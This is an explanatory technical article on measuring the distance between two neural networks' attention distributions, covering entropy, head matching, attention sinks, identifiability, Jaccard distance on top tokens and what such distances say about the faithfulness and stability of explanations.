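# Measuring how far two models' attention distributions differ, and what the distance says about explanation reliability

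## Attention distributions and what a reliable explanation is

Attention is a component of a neural network that gives each token of an input (a word or a piece of a word) a weight, so that tokens with more weight contribute more to the output. The weights on one input are non-negative, sum to 1, and form an attention distribution. Because the weights are easy to read and draw as shading over the text, researchers and developers often show them as an explanation of a prediction. But two networks trained for the same task can make the same prediction while putting their weight on different words. Several measures quantify how far apart two such distributions are. How to interpret that distance as evidence about an explanation's reliability depends on how the weights arise and what one wants from an explanation.

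### From scores to weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out a small text classifier that later comparisons of attention reused. The network turns each token into a vector. An encoder, in most of their experiments a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions), then computes a hidden state hₜ for each token t, a vector that carries information about the token and the words around it. A scoring function compares each hidden state with a query vector Q and gives the token a score, which is a single number. Jain and Wallace used an additive function, v·tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q), where v, W₁ and W₂ are learned parameters, and the scaled dot product, hₜ·Q/√m, where m is the dimension of the vectors.

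Scores can be of any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into weights:

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sₜ is the score of token t, and the sum is over all input tokens. The network multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds the results, and an output layer computes the prediction from the resulting vector.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. A token whose score is higher by 1 gets about 2.72 times the weight, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tripling the scores to 6, 3 and 0 changes the weights to 0.95, 0.05 and about 0.002, which keeps the tokens in the same order but concentrates the weight on the first. Softmax always gives every token a weight above zero, so the support (the set of tokens with weight above zero) is the whole input. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026)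 describes an alternative function, entmax, that sets the weights of the tail of low-scoring tokens to exactly zero.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, apply the same formula many times. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) gives the formula for models that generate text, where each position in the text has its own query and the scaled dot product scores that position and all earlier ones against that query. Every layer repeats this in several parallel units called heads. A transformer therefore has one attention distribution for every position in every head of every layer, whereas Jain and Wallace's classifier has only one per input.

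An attention weight is the share given to the hidden state at one position when the model sums the hidden states. The encoder has already mixed information from neighbouring words into that state, so the weight on a position can differ from the influence of the word printed there. Heat maps shade each word by its weight, and readers usually take the darkest words to be the ones that mattered. Jain and Wallace give the example of a hostile film review in which the token "waste" stands out, and they grant that it is tempting to hold that word largely responsible for the negative verdict. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention explains predictions at all.

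### Sparse and dense attention

Attention is sparse when a few tokens carry nearly all the weight, and dense when the weight spreads over many. (Engineers also use "dense" in a different sense, to mean that the software computes every weight instead of skipping some.) The difference between sparse and dense is one of degree, and two numbers help show where a distribution falls between these extremes.

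The largest attention weight is a simpler measure of concentration. With T tokens, it ranges from 1/T, when all weights are equal, to 1, when one token has all the weight. Jain and Wallace plotted several of their results against it.

The other number is the entropy, which takes in all the weights:

H = −Σₜ αₜ ln αₜ

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln T when all T tokens have equal weight. Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *Scale-invariant attention*, treat it as roughly the logarithm of the number of attended tokens, since equal weights on k tokens give an entropy of exactly ln k. The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is therefore an effective number of tokens, meaning the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. Ecologists calculate an effective number of species in the same way.

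If one of ten tokens has a weight of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.50 and the effective number is 1.65, so the distribution is sparse. If one token has 0.19 and the other nine have 0.09 each, the entropy is 2.27 and the effective number is 9.64, close to the maximum of ten. The largest weight also distinguishes these two cases, but it cannot distinguish a distribution that splits the weight evenly between two tokens from one that puts 0.5 on a single token and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. The largest weight is 0.5 in both, while the effective number is 2 in the first and 6 in the second.

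Attention in real models can be nearly uniform or concentrated on a few tokens. In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided exp(H) by the number of patches in a microscope image and found a ratio above 90% for every model they evaluated. Attention was therefore nearly uniform, although a pathologist would look at one region to answer the same queries. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) reports that language models kept 95% of their benchmark performance with about 1% of the attention scores. Task types with higher entropy also needed more scores, with a correlation of 0.847, which is some evidence that entropy tracks how many tokens a model uses.

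An effective number of tokens means little without the length of the input. Jain and Wallace's datasets include one of film-review sentences, which average 19 tokens, and one of hospital discharge summaries, which average 2,188. Five effective tokens are about a quarter of the average film-review sentence but about 0.2% of the average discharge summary. Anson and colleagues also point out that standard attention tends to spread over more tokens as the text gets longer.

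### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

A "reliable" heat map may mean one that is true to the model, or one that would come out the same if the developers retrained the model. Both are different from a heat map that looks right.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe it as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process and argue for treating it as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. Erasure tests faithfulness by removing the tokens that the explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran a version of this test on four language models, excluding tokens that draw attention but carry no meaning.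 Of the four importance measures they compared, raw attention weights did worst. The other three also used the size of the vectors that attention adds up, and the best of them used their direction as well. This result counts against raw weights as explanations in those models, though the weights still carry some information about which tokens matter. Erasure is only a proxy for faithfulness, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree. It calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

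Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when something that should not matter changes. Usually this is the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, call a model stable if versions of it that differ only in the seed yield similar interpretations of the same test sample.

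Plausibility is agreement with what people find convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists two common ways to measure it: comparing the highlighted words with words that human annotators marked, or asking people directly. Jacovi and Goldberg want to exclude such judgements from tests of faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the more convincing highlights would accompany correct predictions, but the highlights would not show how the model reached those predictions. In a more serious example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes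 the explanation for the model's reasoning.

An explanation can have almost any combination of the three properties. A program that ignored the classifier and always shaded the adjectives in a review would look plausible to most readers. It would also be perfectly stable, because retraining the classifier could not affect it, but it would not be faithful at all. Two retrained classifiers might also each have a faithful heat map, and the maps might differ because the classifiers rely on different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argue in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or a faithful one.

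### Why compare two models

Nobody can observe a neural network's true reasoning directly to check a heat map against it, but comparing two models offers an indirect test. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They call this the Model Assumption. If it holds, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be wrong about at least one of them, and is therefore unfaithful.

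They stated the assumption explicitly so that others could dispute it, and there is good reason to doubt it. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on tabular and image data, varying the starting parameters, the order of the data or the random dropping of units during training. Networks with similar accuracy could assign the same class to an input while the explanation methods credited different features. Apicella and colleagues used four explanation methods, none of them attention, and they caution that such differences do not establish that the networks' internal mechanisms differ. Still, the simplest interpretation is that networks can often reach the right answer in more than one way.

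The practical case for comparing models does not depend on the Model Assumption. Madhyastha and Jain show two sentiment classifiers, trained with the same settings but different seeds, that both label a sentence correctly and with high confidence while attending to completely different words. If a company retrained its classifier every month, the heat map could highlight one set of words in March and another in April, even though the prediction stayed the same. A user who saw both heat maps could not tell from them which highlights to trust, and a user who saw only one could not know that the other existed. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, says that when models of tabular data agree on the prediction but disagree on the explanation, practitioners likewise have no principled reason to prefer either explanation. Among pairs with the same predictions, 35.4%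 ranked the features substantially differently. Most of that disagreement was between models of different kinds, such as decision trees and linear models, so the figure does not estimate how a change of seed affects attention.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer debugging a deployed model needs a heat map that is faithful to that model, regardless of what another model trained the same way would have highlighted. Someone who wants to learn which words make a review positive, or to justify a decision to the person it affects, needs an explanation that would still hold if the model were retrained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful attribution would depend on which model training happened to produce.

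The distance between two attention distributions is direct evidence about stability but only indirect evidence about faithfulness, because a large distance could mean that the two models rely on different words, or that the attention weights poorly reflect which words either model relies on.

### A running example

Models A and B are imaginary sentiment classifiers that both label the ten-token sentence "the film is a brilliant and moving piece of work" as positive. The sentence is made up, though its wording is close to a film review for which Wiegreffe and Pinter show attention maps.

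| Token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| is | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| brilliant | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| and | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| moving | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| piece | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| of | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| work | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A user of Model A would see "brilliant" in the darkest shade and "moving" in a clearly lighter one. A user of Model B would see "moving" in the darkest shade, then "work", then "brilliant". Plausibility doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations, since most readers would accept either adjective as a reason to call the review positive.

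Both distributions lie between the sparse and dense extremes. The largest weight is 0.50 in Model A and 0.45 in Model B, the entropies are 1.59 and 1.66, and the effective numbers of tokens are 4.9 and 5.2. The models look nearly alike by these numbers, but the numbers depend only on the sizes of the weights, so shuffling Model A's weights among the ten words would not change them. Comparing the two heat maps requires a measure that also depends on which word has which weight.

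## What must be matched before two models' attention can be compared

Models A and B in the running example read the same ten words and have one attention distribution each, so their weights can be compared word by word. Real models are rarely this easy to match, because two models may split words differently and a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 distributions for every position in the text. Researchers have to choose which tokens, position, layer and head to compare before computing any distance, and each choice can change the result.

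### The same tokens

Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ between models. If one keeps "brilliant" whole and another cuts it into "brill" and "iant", the two models' lists of attention weights have different lengths, and the pieces must be merged before a distance can be computed. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, had this problem when they compared language models with human readers' eye movements, which were recorded per word. They added up the weights that a word's pieces receive, which keeps all the weight the word received. Where the pieces act as queries, they averaged the pieces' distributions, which keeps each distribution's total at 1.

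Merging word pieces matters most for measures that rank tokens by weight. Suppose Model A's tokenizer split "brilliant" into three pieces with weights of 0.19, 0.16 and 0.15. The top token would then be "moving", with 0.20, even though "brilliant" as a whole had 0.50. Merging can lower the total variation distance (TVD, half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights) by cancelling out differences within a word, but it can never raise it.

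Some tokens have no counterpart, such as a start-of-text marker that only one model uses. Gao and colleagues dropped this marker, which their human readers never saw, and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. This step can change the distribution substantially because the marker often has most of the weight.

### Which position and which layer

Each position in a transformer has its own query, so a comparison must specify which position's attention weights it uses. The natural choice is the position whose output the model uses for its prediction. The classifiers trained in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) use only the output at the first token. In a model that generates text, it is the last position, which predicts the next token.

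In models that generate text, the first position can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1 and any two models agree there. This forced agreement covers a fifth of the positions in a five-token prompt and a fiftieth in a fifty-token prompt, so averaging over all positions tends to make models look more alike on short prompts.

When two models have the same number of layers, researchers usually compare each layer with the same-numbered layer in the other model. Gao and colleagues also compared models of different depths by dividing each model's layers into quarters. Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, instead average the weights over all layers and take one distance per input. This is convenient but dilutes differences in individual layers. If two 12-layer models have identical attention in 11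 layers and no overlap in the twelfth, the TVD between their averages is only 0.083.

Layer depth also affects what attention weights refer to. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much each input token contributes to the hidden states of BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. A token's contribution to the state at its own position shrank with every layer, though it usually remained the largest. So when two models attend to "the same token" in a late layer, they attend to the same position, which holds a different mixture of words in each model.

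### Heads have no fixed counterpart

A transformer layer adds up the contributions of its heads. Reordering the heads, along with their parameters, leaves the sum unchanged, so their numbering is arbitrary. Head 3 in one model may have the same function as head 7 in a retrained copy, or it may have no counterpart there.

Three imaginary models with two heads each, reading a two-token input, show how much depends on the way one handles this:

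| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Model D | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Model E | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Comparing Models C and D by head number gives a TVD of 0.8 for both heads, even though both models contain the same two patterns. Averaging over heads correctly gives a distance of 0. But it also gives 0 between Models C and E, even though each head in C is at a TVD of 0.4 from each head in E. The TVD between averages cannot exceed the mean TVD between paired heads, however the heads are paired. A large distance after averaging is therefore good evidence that the heads differ, but a small one is weak evidence that they agree.

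One-to-one matching pairs each head with a different head in the other model, choosing the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. Twelve heads can be paired in about 479 million ways, but a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one without trying them all. The resulting distance is 0 between Models C and D and 0.4 between Models C and E, which seems right in both cases.

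Best-match search is looser than one-to-one matching because it assigns each head the most similar head in the other model, even if several heads share the same match. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) use it to compare retrained models in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. The result can depend on which model the search starts from. For example, model A might have two heads that attend to the first token, while model B has one that attends to the first token and one that attends to the last. Both of A's heads then have a perfect match in B, but B's last-token head has none in A. One-to-one matching would show the mismatch in either direction.

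### Why the best of many candidates looks similar

Matching and searching both select heads by the same similarity scores they then report, which raises the result even when the models have nothing in common. Suppose the similarity between two unrelated heads were a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A single comparison would average 0.5. The best of 8 independent comparisons would average 0.89, and the best of 64 would average 0.985, because more comparisons give more chances of a high number.

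Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse this effect for researchers who compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best score. For unrelated networks, they show that the expected best score is at most

μ + Cσ√(ln M)

where μ is the average chance similarity, σ describes how widely chance similarities vary, M is the number of pairs searched and C is a constant. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so they provide fewer independent chances than M suggests, but a larger search still tends to inflate the score. Gröger and colleagues studied hidden states, not attention weights. Their bound needs only a similarity measure with a fixed range and a common average, so the argument carries over to heads.

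They correct for this by rerunning the whole search on data with no real correspondence. They shuffle one network's inputs, so that each comparison pairs its result on one input with the other network's result on a different input, and record the best score. After K shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1). If 4 of 999 shuffles reached the real score, the p-value would be 0.005. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) follows the same procedure, applying each shuffle to every layer of the second model before taking the maximum again, so that the chance level includes the effect of selection. With attention weights, one would have to shuffle among texts with the same number of tokens.

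The correction can change a study's conclusion. Earlier work reported that neural networks' representations become more similar as the networks get larger. When Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores, most of that trend disappeared for measures of overall similarity, though networks still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours.

A precaution that takes less work is to choose the matching heads on one set of texts and measure their distance on another. This keeps chance agreement on the first set from lowering the measured distance, but a model with more heads will still have more candidates that are somewhat similar.

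### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, most often the first, that draws much attention regardless of the input's content. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received an average weight above 0.3. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model, 99% of heads met this criterion on ordinary text and 91% on sequences of random tokens. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that the start-of-text marker received almost 80% of the attention for a typical prompt in the largest Llama 3.1 model.

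Sinks persist in newer designs. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a separate, learnable sink to take the surplus weight. It absorbed most of that weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the final design does not include the learnable sink.

A shared sink can make two unrelated distributions look alike. Suppose two models each put 0.8 on the first token and spread the remaining 0.2 evenly over four other tokens, with no overlap between the two sets of four. The table compares the distributions with the sink included, and again after dropping it and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. It includes Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which runs from 0 to 0.693, and Jaccard distance on the top tokens, which is the share of tokens in the two top sets combined that appear in only one of them.

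| Measure | With the sink | Without the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.985 | 0 |
| TVD | 0.2 | 1 |
| JSD | 0.139 | 0.693 |
| Jaccard distance (top 5, then top 4) | 0.89 | 1 |

Cosine similarity is so high because it multiplies the two models' weights for each token, and the sink's product, 0.8 × 0.8, is far larger than any other here. Jaccard distance ignores the size of the weights, so the sink counts as one shared token out of nine. If both models give the sink the same weight s, TVD and JSD equal 1 − s times the distance between the remaining weights, after those are rescaled to sum to 1. With a sink of 0.8, TVD can't exceed 0.2, however differently the models treat the rest of the text.

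Whether to drop the sink depends partly on how much it contributes to the head's output. That output is the sum of the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, so a token with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is small. Gu et al. and Barbero et al. both found unusually small value vectors at the first token. If the sink had a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, it would contribute a vector of length 0.08. If four other tokens shared the remaining weight equally and had value vectors of length 1, each would contribute a vector of length 0.05.

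Barbero and colleagues interpret the sink as a way for a head to do almost nothing. They describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start-of-text marker.

Dropping the sink is justified when the goal is to compare which words of the text two models draw on, and the sink contributes little in both. It hides a real similarity when the heads are idle. Two copies of the apostrophe head, reading a sentence without apostrophes, might each put 0.99 of their weight on the sink. After rescaling, the comparison would rest on the remaining 1% and could give a TVD of 1. Dropping the sink can also hide a real difference. If one head puts 0.9 on the sink and another puts 0.1, and both spread the rest evenly over the same four tokens, TVD falls from 0.8 to 0. It is safer to report each model's sink weight alongside the distance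 on the remaining tokens.

Some evidence also suggests that sinks do more than absorb surplus weight. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that the sinks' value vectors are small but structured, and add a shared bias to the output at every position. Letting more context flow into the sinks improved the models' performance. Deleting the marker from the input is riskier still, because it changes the model's behaviour. When Barbero and colleagues did this with Gemma 7B, its attention became much smoother, and changing a single word affected the other tokens' hidden states much more. The model should run with its marker in place, and any removal should come afterwards.

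Removing only the first token may not be enough, so one should locate the sinks in each head before removing anything. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) identifies the first and eleventh tokens as strong sinks in an example from LLaMA2-7B-Chat, and describes weaker sinks that form only in later layers of some models. In diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes sinks that move around and often fall on mask tokens or white space. Sinks also differ between heads of the same model. *Surgery* (2026) shows a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1.

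Training settings also matter. Gu and colleagues trained small models with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The share of heads with a sink rose from 15% without decay to 41% with a decay of 0.5. The distance between two models trained with different settings may therefore partly reflect differences in the strength of their sinks.

### Different weights can give the same output

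Even two perfectly matched heads can have different attention weights and produce the same output. For example, suppose each head has one-dimensional value vectors and reads three tokens with values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 2. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 also give 2, although the TVD between the two distributions is 0.6. This difference in weights cannot affect later layers through the head's output.

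Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and show when this fails. A change to the weights leaves the output the same if it satisfies one equation for each dimension of the value vectors, and one more equation keeps the total at 1. With more tokens than equations, some change always satisfies them all. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough version of that change also keeps them non-negative. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions per head, so its weights stop being identifiable in this sense at 66 tokens. The possible change is small when nearly all the weight is on one token, because the other weights are already close to zero.

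Bhardwaj and colleagues object that a head cannot produce every set of weights that would give the right output. It computes its scores from queries and keys that also have limited dimensions, which restricts the patterns it can produce across all positions. They sampled film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each. All of them required scores that the head could not produce. This makes the problem less severe than Brunner and colleagues suggested, but Bhardwaj and colleagues still don't think the weights of standard transformers are guaranteed to be unique.

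One response is to compare only the part of the weights that affects the output. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part that the value vectors cancel out and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, effective attention was identical to the raw weights on texts shorter than 64 tokens and correlated with them less as texts grew towards 128. The prominent peak of raw attention on the sentence-separator token in BERT's middle layers disappeared in effective attention. However, effective attention can include negative weights, so it is not a distribution, and measures such as JSD do not apply to it directly.

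Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, propose efficient attention, a variant whose weights still sum to 1, and offer a proof that these weights are never negative. The proof cannot be right in general, because for the three tokens above, with values 1, 2 and 3, their method turns weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 into about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. They also tested pairs of attention distributions that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method had made different while keeping the predictions the same. Both members of each pair had the same efficient attention, up to rounding, so the distance between their raw weights came from differences that did not affect the output.

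All of these results hold the value vectors fixed. Two separately trained models also have different value vectors, so even on short texts, the distance between their attention weights does not determine how much their heads' outputs differ.

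## Jaccard distance on the most-attended tokens

Once two models' attention distributions cover the same tokens, the simplest way to compare them is to look at which words stand out in each heat map. Madhyastha and Jain did this with their retrained classifiers, and separately compared the full weights. They limited the first comparison to the most-attended tokens because most of the remaining weights are close to zero. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, used the same measure on other kinds of importance score because developers commonly show users only the few most important words.

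### Definition

The top-k set of a distribution contains the k tokens with the largest weights. If A and B are the top-k sets of two models on the same input, the Jaccard distance between them is

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where |A ∩ B| is the number of tokens in both sets and |A ∪ B| the number in at least one. The fraction on its own is the Jaccard similarity. The distance is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

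Madhyastha and Jain compare positions in the text, so two occurrences of "the" count as two tokens. If they compared sets of words instead, two models that attend to different occurrences of the same word would appear to agree.

The Jaccard distance ignores the weights and order of the tokens in each set, though a weighted version keeps the weights. In one of Zafar and colleagues' examples, the distance between two classifiers is 0 because they have the same five top tokens for a film review, even though one ranks "fable" first and the other ranks "cultural" first. The distance also treats any two different tokens as equally different. If Model A's top word is "brilliant", the distance at k = 1 is 1 whether Model B's top word is "moving", which is also praise, or "of". This matters for text because, as Zafar and colleagues point out, several words in a review may each be evidence for the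 same verdict.

### The choice of k

For Models A and B in the running example, the distance depends heavily on k:

| k | Model A's top set | Model B's top set | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brilliant | moving | 1 |
| 2 | brilliant, moving | moving, work | 0.67 |
| 3 | brilliant, moving, film | moving, work, brilliant | 0.50 |
| 4 | tie for fourth place | tie for fourth place | undefined |
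| 5 | brilliant, moving, film, piece, work | moving, work, brilliant, film, piece | 0 |

At k = 4, "piece" and "work" tie for the last place in Model A's set, and "film" and "piece" tie in Model B's. The distance is 0 if "work" gets the place in A and "film" gets it in B, and 0.40 for the other three ways of breaking the ties. Ties are harder to notice from k = 6 to k = 9. Five function words have a weight of 0.02 in both models, so a program that always keeps the earliest token would report a distance of 0 only because its sorting rule picks the same words for both.

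Exact ties also occur in real models. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (Zhao, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) analyses sentiment classifiers with no encoder, in which a word's score depends only on its own vector, so a repeated word gets the same weight each time. When there are exact ties, one can report the lowest and highest distance over all ways of breaking them. Near-ties are more common and cause much the same trouble, especially when attention is flat, because a tiny difference in the weights can change which tokens are in the set.

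The table also shows that a researcher could describe the same two heat maps as completely different, half different or identical by choosing k, so it is best to fix k before seeing the results or to report the distance for several values of k. Zafar and colleagues ran their main comparison on the top 25% of tokens and again on the top 10%, and the outcome hardly changed.

A larger k doesn't always give a smaller distance. Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* gives two rankings of ten features (input variables) whose top-3 sets share two members. Their top-4 sets still share only two, so the Jaccard distance rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

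One way to set the size of the top set is to use a fixed k. This suits a display that always highlights the same number of words, but it covers a large part of a short text and almost none of a long one. Another way is to take the top K per cent, which adjusts for length. Madhyastha and Jain used the top 20%, which is about 4 words of their average film-review sentence but about 438 of their average hospital discharge summary for anaemia. Few readers would find 438 highlighted words useful as an explanation, so on long texts the distance measures something other than what a user notices.

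The third option is the smallest set of tokens that holds a fixed share of the weight, such as 75%. In the running example, this gives three tokens for each model and a distance of 0.50. The set grows as attention becomes denser, which restores some information about the weights. But a large distance can then mean either that the models attend to different words or only that one spreads its weight more widely. Suppose one model puts 0.91 on "brilliant" and 0.01 on each of nine other words, while another puts 0.19 on "brilliant" and 0.09 on each of the others. The 75% set has one token for the first model and eight for the second, so the distance is 0.875, even though both models rank "brilliant" first and weight the other nine words equally.

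### From shared tokens to distance

If two sets of k tokens have m tokens in common, their union has 2k − m tokens, because adding the two sizes counts each shared token twice. Their Jaccard similarity is therefore m/(2k − m).

A simpler measure is the overlap rate, m/k, the fraction of each list that also appears in the other. Zhao and colleagues used it to compare a classifier's attention with the eye movements of human readers. The two measures always agree on whether one pair of sets overlaps more than another pair of the same size, but their values can differ a good deal:

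| Share of each list missing from the other | Overlap rate | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.86 |

At a Jaccard distance of 0.5, the two lists share m = 2k/3 tokens, so only a third of each list differs. In the running example this happens at k = 3, where the models share two of their three words.

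A report that "half the tokens differ" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean a Jaccard distance of 0.5, where a third of each list differs, or that half of each list differs, which is a Jaccard distance of 0.67. Madhyastha and Jain write that on average 40–60% of the most important units differ between seeds, and they also express Jaccard distance as a percentage. If their figures are Jaccard distances, 25% of each list differs for a text at the lower end and 43% for a text at the upper end. If they are shares of each list, the Jaccard distances are 0.57 and 0.75.

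This formula can't exactly convert averages over many texts. Zhao and colleagues found that the attention mechanism and human readers shared about 50% of their top four words in one collection of sentences and about 40% in another. If every sentence in the first collection had two of the four words in common, the average Jaccard distance would be 0.67. If half the sentences had all four in common and the other half had none, the average overlap would still be 50%, but the average Jaccard distance would be 0.50. A paper should therefore state its formula and calculate each measure text by text before averaging.

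### What unrelated models would score

Two models with unrelated attention will still share some top tokens by luck. Suppose each selects k of the n tokens in a text at random. Each token in A's set has a probability of k/n of also being in B's, so the sets share k²/n tokens on average. If p = k/n is the fraction of the text selected, the average overlap rate is p and the average Jaccard similarity is about

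p / (2 − p)

On the top 20% of tokens, two unrelated models would have an expected Jaccard similarity of about 0.2/1.8, or 0.11, so their average distance would be about 0.89, not 1. The chance distance is about 0.95 for the top 10% and 0.67 for the top half. In a long text, a distance of 0.67 would therefore show clear agreement on the top 20% of tokens but no more than chance agreement on the top half.

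The formula is approximate because it converts an average. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, give the exact value, which weights each possible similarity by its probability:

Σₘ [m / (2k − m)] · C(k, m) · C(n − k, k − m) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. For four tokens out of 20, the exact average distance is 0.88. The individual probabilities also show how coarse the scale is on a text this short:

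| Shared tokens out of 4 | Jaccard distance | Probability for random sets, 20-token text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37.6% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 46.2% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 14.9% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.02% |

With four tokens in each set, the distance can take only five values, and replacing one token in one of two identical sets raises it from 0 to 0.40. Random sets share at least two of their four tokens, which gives a distance of 0.67 or less, in about one text out of six. A distance of 0.67 on one sentence is therefore weak evidence that two models agree, though an average of 0.67 over several hundred sentences would be strong evidence. On a discharge summary of 2,188 tokens, a single text gives a stable reading, because about 95% of random pairs of top-20% sets would have a distance between 0.87 and 0.91.

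The coarseness of Jaccard distance on small sets also complicates comparisons between kinds of explanation. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared the top 25% of sentences in film reviews with the top 25% of tokens, using importance scores from SHAP, a method that estimates how much the prediction changes when parts of the text are missing. Two models trained from different starting parameters had identical top sentences in 53% of cases but never had identical top tokens. Between a trained model and an untrained one, the top sentences had no overlap in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for the top tokens. The researchers concluded that sentence explanations are more robust, but both differences could come partly from the number of items. In a review of eight sentences, the top 25% is two sentences, and the only possible distances are 0, 0.67 and 1. Complete agreement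 and complete disagreement are both much easier to reach with two items than with fifty.

Random sets are also too easy a baseline in many cases, because two models can agree for reasons unrelated to what they learned about the task. Zafar, Donini and colleagues compared trained classifiers with copies whose final layers they had reset to random values, leaving the encoder unchanged. They ranked tokens by gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each token's vector. Averaged over 16 combinations of model and dataset, the Jaccard distance on the top 25% of tokens was 0.31 between trained and reset classifiers, and 0.32 between two fully trained classifiers. Random sets of this size would be about 0.86 apart, so both pairs agreed strongly, but the two trained classifiers agreed no more than the trained and reset ones. Most of that agreement probably comes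 from the encoder, since the reset classifiers had lost what their final layers had learned. These figures are for gradients, but attention weights need the same kind of control, such as an untrained model or the shuffled texts described earlier.

### The Jaccard distance is a metric

A distance is a metric in the mathematical sense if it is 0 only between identical objects, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The Jaccard distance on sets meets the first two conditions by definition, and the third has a short proof.

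Jaccard distance satisfies the triangle inequality. To see why, suppose we put all the tokens in a random order and find the first token from each set. The first token from A ∪ B is equally likely to be any of its members, and A and B have the same first token exactly when that token belongs to both. The Jaccard distance between A and B is therefore the probability that their first tokens differ. If A and C have different first tokens, B's first token must differ from at least one of them, so the distance between A and C is at most the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C.

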